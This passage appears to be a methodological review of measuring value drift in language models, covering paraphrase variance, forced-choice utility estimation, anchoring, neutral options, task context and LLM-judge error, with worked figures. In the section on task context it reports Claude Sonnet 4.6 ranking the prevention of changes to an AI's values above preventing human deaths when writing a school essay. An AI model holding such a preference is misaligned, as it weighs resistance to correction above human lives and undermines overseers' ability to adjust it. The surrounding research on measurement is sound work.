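An average over wordings can hide many differences in individual results. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models paraphrased factual and mathematical questions with random sampling turned off. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 points. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when they scored its most common result across wordings instead of its result on the original wording. But the two results differed on 21.8 per cent of the questions, and results varied across wordings on 39.8 per cent.

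Drift is worth calculating separately for each wording. Suppose a model's support for a view rises by 6, 5 and 7 points under three wordings and falls by 2 under a fourth. The mean rise is 4 points, but the changes vary between wordings, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Some of that variation may be sampling noise, which researchers should estimate from repeated answers before attributing the variation to wording.

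The worst result across wordings matters if a developer needs to know whether any ordinary phrasing leads a model to endorse something harmful. However, this result depends heavily on how many wordings are tested. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering acceptably in each wording, independently of the others, it has a 59 per cent chance of doing so in all of five wordings but only a 12 per cent chance in all of 20. Noise also makes the worst result look worse than it is, just as it exaggerates the most extreme of several checkpoints. With 20 wordings and a random error of 2 points in each, the lowest estimate will be 3.7 points too low on average.

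Maia Polo and colleagues report quantiles instead, such as the score that 5 per cent of prompts fall below. A quantile doesn't keep getting more extreme as researchers add prompts, although estimating an extreme quantile takes more answers than estimating the median.

The mean across wordings and orders is enough to measure a model's general leaning. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that smaller models sometimes changed their vote on a motion when the prompt changed, while larger ones rarely did. The broad political pattern was the same in every version of the prompt.

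### How many wordings are enough

The first few extra wordings help the most. In the illustration, with 200 questions asked once in each wording, the smallest detectable difference falls as follows:

| Wordings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable difference | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.028 |

The last figure is above zero because the choice of questions still adds noise, which only more questions can reduce. The table assumes independent wordings and known variances, so a real study with three or five wordings would need a higher threshold.

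Whether to add questions or wordings first depends on the test. On the general knowledge test that Messing analysed, where wording added little noise, the best plan was to use every question before adding wordings. With a large budget, this roughly halved the error compared with using every question in one wording. Maia Polo and colleagues found that changing the template typically moved a model's accuracy by about 10 points within a subject, but by much less when they averaged over 57 subjects, apparently because the effects in different subjects cancelled out. Wording effects may cancel less in a value survey if one phrase makes the model more agreeable on every topic.

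Five wordings may not be enough to establish a model's answer to a single question. When Subasic and colleagues had models rate texts on numerical scales, a majority of the five prompts agreed on a rating in only 59 per cent of cases. For an average over many questions, five to ten varied wordings seem a reasonable start, followed by a pilot study to check whether more would help. Claims about single questions or rare answers need more wordings than that.

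### The cost of dropping unstable questions

Another way to get a steadier score is to remove questions whose answers depend on the wording. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested models on 239 political statements from seven European countries. They varied the statements and the order of the answer labels, sampled 30 replies to each prompt, and kept only the statements on which a model passed every test. This filtering reduced the variation between prompt templates for every model except GPT-3.5.

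The selection also left very few statements on some topics. Flan-T5, a mid-sized model, averaged fewer than six reliable statements on migration and fewer than six on law and order. The stance score is close to zero both when a model's answers balance out and when it has hardly any reliable answers, so a model with erratic views on migration can look neutral. The tests were also demanding. A perfectly consistent respondent would always reverse their answer when a statement was negated, giving an agreement of −1, but six human participants reached only −0.69.

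In drift studies, this kind of selection can remove the change the researcher is looking for. Suppose 80 of 100 questions get the same answer at both checkpoints in every wording. On the other 20, an average of 10 per cent of wordings get a yes at the earlier checkpoint, and half of each question's wordings do at the later one. The true drift across all 100 questions is 8 points. If the researcher keeps only the questions on which all wordings agree, those 20 are dropped, the measured drift is zero, and the reliability score is excellent.

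Removing unstable questions can also change which values the survey covers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that answers about tradition were more consistent across prompts than answers about benevolence or security. Keeping only the stable questions would give tradition more weight.

Subasic and colleagues found that the rating most prompts agreed on matched human ratings better than the average rating did, but the majority method skipped cases where no rating had a majority. When they used the average for those cases instead, the advantage disappeared in two of three datasets. Much of the apparent improvement seems to have come from leaving out hard cases.

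A total score can be reliable even if it includes unstable questions. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that models gave the same answer to an identical repeated question only 70.5 per cent of the time, but their averages over 35 such questions correlated at 0.915 between the two rounds.

Researchers who need to shorten a survey should at least choose the questions using different data from the data they use to measure reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) selected questions using half of its test runs and recalculated reliability on the other half. The reliability estimates barely changed, so chance results in the runs used for selection had not inflated them. But both halves came from the same models, so this doesn't show that the questions would stay reliable after further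 training.

### What the average describes

Some critics would say that averaging a model's answers over many wordings produces a score for an opinion that doesn't exist. If a model answers yes to half of the wordings and no to the rest, an average of 50 per cent doesn't show that it has a moderate opinion. Ceron and colleagues argue that a model whose answers depend on the phrasing is merely reacting to linguistic details. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) adds to this doubt. Items meant to measure the same value got similar scores in established questionnaires, even after averaging over prompts. When the test instead used the probabilities that models gave to possible responses, items for the same value varied almost as much as randomly grouped items.

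An average over many wordings describes a population of prompts, much as an unemployment rate describes a country rather than any one person in it. Hardy and Kim, for example, treat their three types of prompt as a sample from a wider set of common strategies. If support rises from 50 to 60 per cent over a stated set of wordings, the model's answers to those wordings have changed, whether or not it has an underlying opinion.

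That reply is convincing for drift, but it only works if researchers state which population of prompts they are sampling. "All fair ways of asking" is too vague to sample from, and 20 paraphrases by one model reflect that model's style more than the public's. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the prompts. Two teams could reasonably choose different sets and find different amounts of drift in the same pair of checkpoints.

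Even a well-chosen set of survey questions shows only how a model answers survey questions. People more often ask a model to draft a speech or summarise an argument than to rate its agreement with a statement, and Trhlik and colleagues found that such tasks changed models' choices far more than paraphrasing did. Adding more paraphrases would also not close the gap that *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports between how models describe themselves and how they behave, which appeared even though its questionnaire scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93.

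## Choice tasks: steadier answers, and what they measure

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) inferred models' values from forced choices among 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt offers two as options A and B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only a letter in reply. Other choice tasks describe a dilemma and ask what to do, which is closer to observing behaviour.

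The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the team asked the model about only 8,965 of them, presenting each pair ten times in each order. They then used a statistical model to place all the outcomes on one scale. An outcome's position on that scale is its utility.

### From choices to utilities

The simplest such model is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*u*ₓ − *u*ᵧ)))

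Here *u*ₓ and *u*ᵧ are the utilities of the two options. If they are equal, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An option whose utility is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose utility is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. The difference in utility therefore equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of that choice.

Suppose a checkpoint makes these choices among three outcomes, with ten answers in each order:

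| Pair | First outcome chosen | Log-odds | Prediction after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less poverty or a kayak | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.39 | 79% |
| A kayak or no change | 15 of 20 (75%) | 1.10 | 73% |
| Less poverty or no change | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2.20 | 91% |

If the choices fitted the model perfectly, the third log-odds would be the sum of the other two, 2.49. It is only 2.20, so the utilities have to be a compromise. When every pair has been compared equally often, a simple method is to average each outcome's log-odds over all three outcomes, counting the comparison with itself as zero:

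less poverty: (1.39 + 2.20 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.20

kayak: (−1.39 + 1.10 + 0) ÷ 3 = −0.10

no change: (−1.10 − 2.20 + 0) ÷ 3 = −1.10

The utility of less poverty is then 1.30 higher than that of the kayak, which predicts that the model will choose less poverty over the kayak 79 per cent of the time. Statistical software normally uses maximum likelihood instead, which gives nearly the same utilities here.

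Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstone model. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean *μ*, with standard deviation *σ*, and that the model picks whichever outcome is higher at that moment:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability of choosing the outcome with the higher mean is Φ(0.71), or 76 per cent. Each outcome has its own *σ*, so a Thurstone model can represent a language model whose choices are steady about poverty but erratic about kayaks.

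### Why two checkpoints need a common anchor

Both formulas use only the difference between two utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and many programs set the average utility to zero. This does no harm when studying a single checkpoint, but it makes comparing utilities between two checkpoints misleading.

Suppose that training raises the appeal of less poverty by 1.5 relative to both other outcomes, and that the choice between the kayak and no change stays as it was. Here are the utilities with the average set to zero and with "no change" set to zero:

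| Outcome | Average at zero, before → after | "No change" at zero, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Less poverty | 1.20 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 3.80 |
| Kayak | −0.10 → −0.60 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| No change | −1.10 → −1.60 | 0 → 0 |

When the average is set to zero, the model seems to value kayaks less than it did. Trhlik and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing "no change" at zero when they compared the same model in different tasks. That anchor is still a convention, because choices can't show whether a model has come to care more about poverty or less about everything else, including the anchor.

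Anchoring also adds error, because any error in measuring the anchor carries over to every other utility. In the example, the utility of less poverty has a typical sampling error of about 0.31 when the average is set to zero and 0.56 when "no change" is set to zero. Comparing the anchor with many other outcomes reduces the extra error. Another option is to skip the utilities and compare how often the two checkpoints make each choice, which needs no anchor.

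The unit of the scale can change as well. Doubling every *μ* and *σ* in a Thurstone model leaves all the probabilities the same, so that model needs a second fixed point. In a Bradley-Terry model, the unit depends on how random the choices are. If a later checkpoint ignores the content in 30 per cent of cases and chooses by position instead, averaging over both orders turns a 90 per cent preference into 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 per cent, and the utility gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. When all the utilities shrink towards the anchor like this, the most likely explanation is that the checkpoint is noisier, not that it has lost its preferences.

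A utility depends on what the model believes as well as what it values. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that already believes cancer has been cured may place little value on news of a cure. Post-training that adds recent facts could therefore change a utility without changing any value. Stating the relevant background in the prompt, such as "cancer has not been cured", would reduce this risk.

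### Evidence that choices are steady

A utility model can be fitted to any choices, including random ones, so the test is whether it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of new pairs. For a simulated model that answered A or B at random, the figure was 50.3 per cent. GPT-4o's more frequent choice also made up an average of 90.3 per cent of its answers to each pair. The random model's average was 58.7 per cent, because 20 random answers rarely split ten to ten.

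Mazeika and colleagues then varied the prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the prompts into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced A and B with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put long software-engineering records before the prompts. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. When the temperature changed, the correlations were above 0.99. This is encouraging, but a correlation can be high even if all the gaps between outcomes have shrunk, so these results do not rule out the change of unit described above.

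Order effects persisted. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. GPT-4o answered A in either order when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way for models to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow them to state it. Counting such pairs as evenly split also improved the utilities' predictions of other choices, which supports this interpretation.

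Dilemmas can give steady scores too. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten basic values such as security or benevolence. This gave 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. They gave ten leading models these questions and a 40-item questionnaire about the same values, using five versions of each prompt. For each value, they divided the standard deviation across the versions by the average score. The result averaged 9.3 per cent for the questionnaire and 2.5 per cent for the dilemmas.

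The dilemma test as a whole was steadier than the questionnaire, which is useful in itself, but the comparison doesn't show that choices are almost four times as steady as ratings, or even that one dilemma is steadier than one questionnaire item. Each value had about four items in the questionnaire and appeared in about 6,000 of the dilemma questions. If rewording affected every question independently, that difference in length alone would make the dilemma score about 39 times as steady (√(6,000 ÷ 4)). The percentage variation also depends on where a scale starts. A variation of 0.3 points is 10 per cent of an average rating of 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, but 15 per cent if the scale runs from 0 to 5, because the same rating is then recorded as 2.

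### Whether a steady measure still moves

How well a score detects drift depends on how far it moves when values change, divided by its standard error. Suppose some training moves a questionnaire score by 10 points with a standard error of 4, and a choice score by 2 points with a standard error of 1. The choice score has a quarter of the standard error, but it is the worse detector because it shifts by only 2 standard errors, compared with 2.5 for the questionnaire.

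Huang and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this. Across the ten values, the dilemma scores of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, even though five of the models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones. On the questionnaire, most pairs correlated above 0.85, but Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70. The models may really make the same decisions, or some of the actions may just be better advice. One question concerns a separated father who wants to take his son to his new partner's house. The options include proposing a meeting about the parents' earlier agreement and using one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted. Most advisers would probably prefer the meeting, whatever their values.

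The human results fit that explanation. The average scores of 47 American participants correlated at 0.99 with the models' scores. Correlations for individual participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, though part of that spread is noise because each person answered only about 110 of the questions.

Instructions can change the dilemma scores. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, the models did so 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. But an explicit instruction is a far stronger influence than most post-training, so this result gives little evidence about whether the test would detect a small drift.

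A planted change is more informative. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the choices of simulated American citizens with varied backgrounds. Its agreement with their majority choice rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on new pairs, so forced choices can detect a change in the weights. But the training questions had the same format as the test and drew on the same 373 outcomes, so the model could have learned little more than how to answer this kind of question. A series of increasing training doses, like the one Kaplan used, would show how small a change the method can detect, but neither paper reports one.

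Drift is also harder to detect when a model is very decisive. If a checkpoint chooses one outcome 99.9 per cent of the time and a later one chooses it 98 per cent of the time, 20 answers from each will usually look identical, even though the utility gap in a Bradley-Terry model has fallen from 6.9 to 3.9. Small shifts are much easier to see on pairs where the earlier checkpoint's answers are divided, so a survey meant to detect drift should include plenty of these pairs.

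### When the model may decline to choose

A forced choice produces a ranking even if the model has no preference. This matters most for a much-discussed result from Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They estimated such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

utility = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

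The logarithm makes exchange rates look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If *a* is 0.5 in both countries, a utility gap of 1.15 produces a rate of ten to one, and an increase of 0.35 in that gap between checkpoints would double the rate.

Khan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o still ranks countries when it can express no preference. They asked it whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, using all pairs of the 11 countries from the original study, in both directions. On a four-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50. This is not an exact replication, because the original study converted answers into scores differently, but the difference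 between the two scales is hard to dismiss.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the way the question is asked largely creates the apparent preferences. One could also argue that a model trained to treat people equally will choose "No preference" when it can, and that forcing it to choose exposes a weak underlying preference. Averaging over both orders doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because it removes ties that the model breaks by position but not ties that it breaks by some trivial feature of the content, such as how often a country's name appeared in its training data.

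Both formats have a weakness when used to measure drift. The forced choice may detect a change in how a model breaks ties, which hardly anyone would call a change in values. The format with a neutral option would miss any shift too weak to draw the model away from "No preference". But if a checkpoint that used to value all lives equally starts to favour one country even when it can answer "No preference", that is a more serious finding than a shift in forced choices.

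A neutral option can also upset comparisons between different kinds of test. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. They obtained a stated ranking by asking directly which of two values the model puts first, and a revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some runs the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings. The match between the two rankings depended heavily on where they allowed neutral answers:

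| Neutral answers allowed in | Rank correlation between stated and revealed values |
|---|---|
| Neither test | varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| The stated test only | higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Both tests | near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row is plausible, because if the model can avoid comparisons on which it has no firm view, the remaining answers are the ones most likely to show up in its decisions. The collapse in the third row may be due more to the ranking method than to the models. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and linking all the values in one ranking takes at least 15 comparisons. A model that is neutral on 90 per cent of the pairs leaves only 12 comparisons, which is too few. When asked directly, the models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time.

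Dropping neutral answers can create false drift, just as dropping refusals can, so a change in the ranking means little unless the drift study also reports the share of neutral answers at each checkpoint.

### Making an option better

Ajayi and colleagues used weaker and stronger versions of the same statements to test whether a model's utility for an outcome falls when the outcome improves. An example in their instructions ranges from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Pairing each of 100 statements with 30 alternatives gave 3,000 curves per model, each based on 20 answers per version. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves.

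| Model | Picks the better of two versions | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |

GPT-5.4 almost always recognised the better version when it saw two versions side by side. But when each version was compared with a third outcome, the better one often did worse. Ajayi and colleagues see this as evidence against the coherent values that the earlier study reported. They also found no steady improvement with size, since GPT-5.4 mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning.

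Noise alone can make a curve fail. If a model's true rate of choosing a statement rose evenly from 35 to 65 per cent, 20 independent answers per version would usually produce at least one drop by chance. The experiment used temperature zero, which should reduce that noise but may not remove it. Most curves also had a significant trend, so the strength of a statement influenced the choices.

The pass rate is also too lenient in one way, because a flat curve passes. A model that chose the statement every time, however weak the version, would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of all 16 configurations and the lowest share of significant trends, and its average rate of choosing a statement barely changed between the weakest and strongest versions. Its choices were orderly, but a moderate change in how much it valued something would be hard to detect from them.

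The two measures suggest that utilities are more trustworthy for large differences than for small ones. As a check, a drift study could include a few statements, each in several strengths. If a drift in the utility of "less poverty" is no larger than the erratic jumps between neighbouring versions of that statement, it is weak evidence of a change in values. The evidence may also be stronger for some subjects than for others. GPT-5.4 without reasoning passed on 56 per cent of curves about life and species but 7 per cent of those about religion, although the religion figure comes from a single statement.

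### The task around the choice

The choices described so far were bare questions. Trhlik and colleagues instead placed choices inside four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script). They named the task in a line at the start and added a line at the end telling the model to reason within that task before answering A or B. A fifth, neutral version had no writing task. They tested models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

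In the first experiment the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. There are 105 pairs of countries, and the team repeated each comparison 20 times per task. For every trait, they tested whether two tasks produced different choices. They then varied the wording and the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B, so the three sources of variation can be compared on one model:

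| What changed | Comparisons | Significant shifts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 | 5% |
| Surrounding task | 60 | 22 | 37% |

Temperature had no visible effect, since the 5 per cent of tests that showed a shift is the share expected by chance. The paraphrasing result could also be luck, because 30 independent tests with no real effect would give three or more significant results about 19 per cent of the time, but 22 shifts between tasks are too many to explain that way. These percentages measure how often a shift was detectable, not how large it was. Still, they show that passing a paraphrase test is little evidence that preferences will hold up in a different task.

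The other models followed the same pattern to different degrees. Llama 3.1 8B had significant shifts in 15 of 60 comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33. All five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. A bare question is therefore one more context, and often an unusual one, so it can't measure what a model prefers in general.

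The second experiment used 50 outcomes from the earlier utility study, including nuclear war, sums of money and deaths averted in seven regions. Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair 20 times in each task and fitted a Thurstone model to each set of choices. The utility rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, which reflects stable broad priorities, such as preferring a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war.

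Even with a correlation of 0.96, each of the 50 outcomes could have moved by about four places. Between at least two tasks, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly, and the changes were larger in some areas than others. Among the outcomes about human life, Qwen's rankings in two of the tasks correlated at only 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them in the neutral, news and Reddit versions.

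The exchange rates varied more than the rankings, but they are harder to measure. The rate at which models traded money for human life differed by a median factor of 1.89 between the highest and lowest of the five tasks. Some of that difference is noise, since comparing the extremes of five estimates exaggerates the variation. Rates between other outcomes sometimes differed by a factor of 20 or more. Calculating a rate involves dividing by a utility, and when that utility is close to zero, a tiny shift in it can produce a difference that large. Rankings or choice probabilities are therefore a safer basis for claims about drift.

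### Comparing checkpoints with choices

Like a wording effect, an effect of the surrounding task cancels out when checkpoints are compared, unless training changes it. Trhlik and colleagues tested finished models, so they did not measure whether training changes it. Researchers can keep the task the same and limit their claim to it, or deliberately sample several tasks and treat the task as a source of variance, like wording.

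In the worked illustration of generalizability theory, the smallest detectable difference was 0.037 with 200 questions in 20 wordings. Suppose a checkpoint's score typically moves by a further 5 points (0.05) depending on the task, in a way that differs between checkpoints. A claim about tasks in general would then need a difference of 0.143 with one task, or 0.072 with five. Adding paraphrases of the bare question would not help. Researchers should still report the drift in each task separately, because a rise of 10 points in news articles and none elsewhere is a different finding from a rise of 2 points everywhere.

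Both checkpoints should also be measured on the same pairs. Mazeika and colleagues had a program choose most of the pairs during measurement, favoring outcomes with similar estimated utilities. This reduces the number of answers needed to measure one model, but it would give two checkpoints different questions. It is safer to have the program choose pairs for the earlier checkpoint, add other pairs at random, and then collect new answers to the combined list from both checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint needs new answers because the program picked some pairs for looking evenly balanced, and part of that balance will have been due to chance.

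Which tasks to sample depends on what the model is for. A company whose model mostly drafts emails and summarises reports learns more from choices embedded in emails and reports than from those in video scripts. It may also want to include the bare question, since most published results are based on that version.

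## Values read from free text, and the error of the judge

A model given a forced choice inside a news article can still only pick A or B, whereas people who ask a chatbot about immigration get a few paragraphs, which may take a side, set out both sides or decline to answer. Many researchers therefore let the model answer in its own words. Without a list of options, the model can't favour the first one, and it can attach conditions that a survey has no room for. But a judge then has to turn each reply into a number, and its errors become part of the value score. Bhatia and colleagues collected 2,750 replies from each checkpoint, or about 33,000 for a training run with 12 checkpoints.

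### From one reply to a topic score

Suppose a model answers the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with a no, because employers need the workers, but adds that the border should be orderly. To judge a reply, Bhatia and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the reply, the topic and three options: A for support, B for neutral and C for opposition. The topic here is immigration, so a no to this question counts as support.

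They then read the judge's probabilities for the three letters. Suppose GPT-4o gives A 80 per cent, B 15 per cent and C 3 per cent, with 2 per cent on other words. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.98 gives 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03, and the reply's support score is the 0.82 for A. If the other four replies to the question score 0.90, 0.30, 0.75 and 0.88, the question's average is 0.73. The topic score is the average over 50 such questions.

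If the judge had misread the first reply and given it a support score of 0.10, the topic score would have fallen by only 0.003. But the topic score can change a lot if the judge makes the same mistake in every reply of a certain style.

The judge can also mislabel answers if its prompt doesn't define support. For "family and relationship values", one of the 11 topics, supportive answers in the planted preference data accepted non-traditional relationships and opposing answers defended traditional families. The judge's prompt contains only the topic's name, so GPT-4o could easily count a defence of traditional families as support for family values. That may be why training the smaller Llama model with DPO on the opposing answers raised both its opposition score, by 0.20, and its support score, by 0.18.

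### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some judge error is random. The judge may give the same reply different verdicts on different occasions, and over thousands of replies these differences mostly cancel. Consistent errors don't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes them with two rates. For a judge that sorts replies into supportive and not supportive, the sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of supportive replies it recognises, and the specificity *q*₀ is the share of other replies it correctly rejects. If the true share of supportive replies is *θ*, the measured share is:

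*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

The paper's example has *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, so a true share of 50 per cent comes out as 60 per cent. If the rates are the same at both checkpoints, the measured drift is:

*p*′ − *p* = (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)(*θ*′ − *θ*)

The factor in front is 0.6 in this example, so a real rise of 20 points is measured as a rise of 12. Steady error rates in the judge therefore make drift look smaller but don't create false drift. False drift appears when the rates differ between checkpoints, as they will if the judge's errors depend on style and training changes the style.

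A judge's marks can correlate highly with the correct ones even when its errors mostly go in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Its totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.92. Yet it gave credit for 10.4 per cent of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1 per cent of those present, so nearly all its mistakes made the answers look better. A standard coefficient of internal consistency didn't reveal this bias, because it was 0.52 for both the judge's marks and the correct ones.

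### A judge that reads hedging as neutrality

Suppose careful human readers would classify 60 per cent of the replies at each checkpoint as supporting immigration, 20 per cent as neutral and 20 per cent as opposing it. Training changes only the style. Among the replies that take a side, the share hedged with long qualifications rises from 20 to 70 per cent. The judge wrongly labels 20 per cent of the hedged replies as neutral, and 2 per cent of the plain ones.

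| Stance | True share at both checkpoints | Judge, earlier | Judge, later | Apparent drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 60% | 56.6% | 51.2% | −5.4 |
| Neutral | 20% | 24.5% | 31.7% | +7.2 |
| Oppose | 20% | 18.9% | 17.1% | −1.8 |

The model appears to have become more neutral, although the true shares haven't changed. Collecting more replies would not help, just as it would not help with a growing preference for the first option.

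Whether a model that hedges more has become more neutral depends on how the researcher defines neutrality, and judge prompts often leave this vague. The judge prompt in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) assigns the same code to balanced texts and to texts that give too little information as the reason for not choosing. If hedging matters to a study, it is better to score it separately from stance.

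The evidence that judges react to style comes mostly from ratings of quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose answers with versions that had the same content but used markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was nearly indifferent. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites findings that judges favour longer answers more than people do, and that they favour answers they wrote themselves. A judge that overrates long answers won't necessarily misread their stance, but researchers can't safely assume that it reads short and long answers equally well.

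### What 92 per cent agreement leaves open

Two members of Bhatia's team checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 replies and agreed with 92 per cent of them. That is good agreement for a three-category task, but the problem above could still be present. In the worked example, a sample drawn equally from both checkpoints would also give 92 per cent agreement on average, with about two errors among the 50 earlier replies and six among the 50 later ones. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so the check would probably not reveal that the judge was less accurate at the later checkpoint.

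The overall agreement figure is also imprecise, because with 100 cases its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 85 to 96 per cent. The two researchers seem to have looked at the judge's stance probabilities while checking, which can bias people towards its verdict.

A larger check used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rescore 25,000 replies. It gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93.4 per cent of cases, and the two sets of probabilities correlated at 0.89. This makes it unlikely that the main results depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. However, two judges can agree because they make the same mistake, for example if both label hedged support as neutral. Calculating every drift separately with each judge would be more informative than comparing their labels, because it would show whether the disagreements concentrate at particular checkpoints.

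The length limit may matter more than the choice of judge. Bhatia and colleagues cut off replies after 256 tokens, so a reply that describes both sides before reaching a conclusion can lose the conclusion. The judge then correctly labels the rest neutral. If training makes replies longer, more of them lose their endings. None of these errors is likely to explain the 38-point rise in neutrality after training on WildChat, but they are a more serious concern for the shifts of about 10 points during preference optimization.

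### More questions cannot make up for one judge

If a judge overrates a checkpoint's writing style by 3 points on every question, asking more questions won't help. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this matters for general quality benchmarks. The study covers 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), which nine judges scored from 0 to 5, three times per answer. The error formula has the same form as the one for drift, with judges in place of wordings. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the scores approaches a ceiling:

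ceiling = σₛ² ÷ (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

Here σₛ² is the variance between the systems. The interaction variance, σₛⱼ², measures how much a particular judge overrates or underrates particular systems compared with other judges. If σₛ² is 6 and σₛⱼ² is 4, the ceiling is 0.60. Averaging over two judges halves σₛⱼ² and raises the ceiling to 0.75.

| Source of questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
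|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions. The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate from another provider, so the figures for the six current judges are the fairer guide. Even by those figures, a single judge can't reach a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench, however many questions it scores.

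Better instructions can help as much as adding judges. When Anand replaced a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986, although that estimate comes from only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair should be judged in both orders. A drift study could likewise show a judge one reply from each checkpoint and ask which is more supportive of immigration.

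For drift, the corresponding term is a checkpoint-by-judge interaction. In the illustration of generalizability theory, the smallest detectable difference was 0.037 with 200 questions in 20 wordings. If each judge typically shifts a checkpoint's score by a further 3 points, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.091 with one judge and 0.061 with three. With one judge, it would still be 0.083 even with unlimited questions and wordings. The real interaction could be smaller, because two checkpoints of one model usually write more alike than two models from different companies.

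Margins of error computed by resampling the questions leave out this term. In Anand's data, these margins were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

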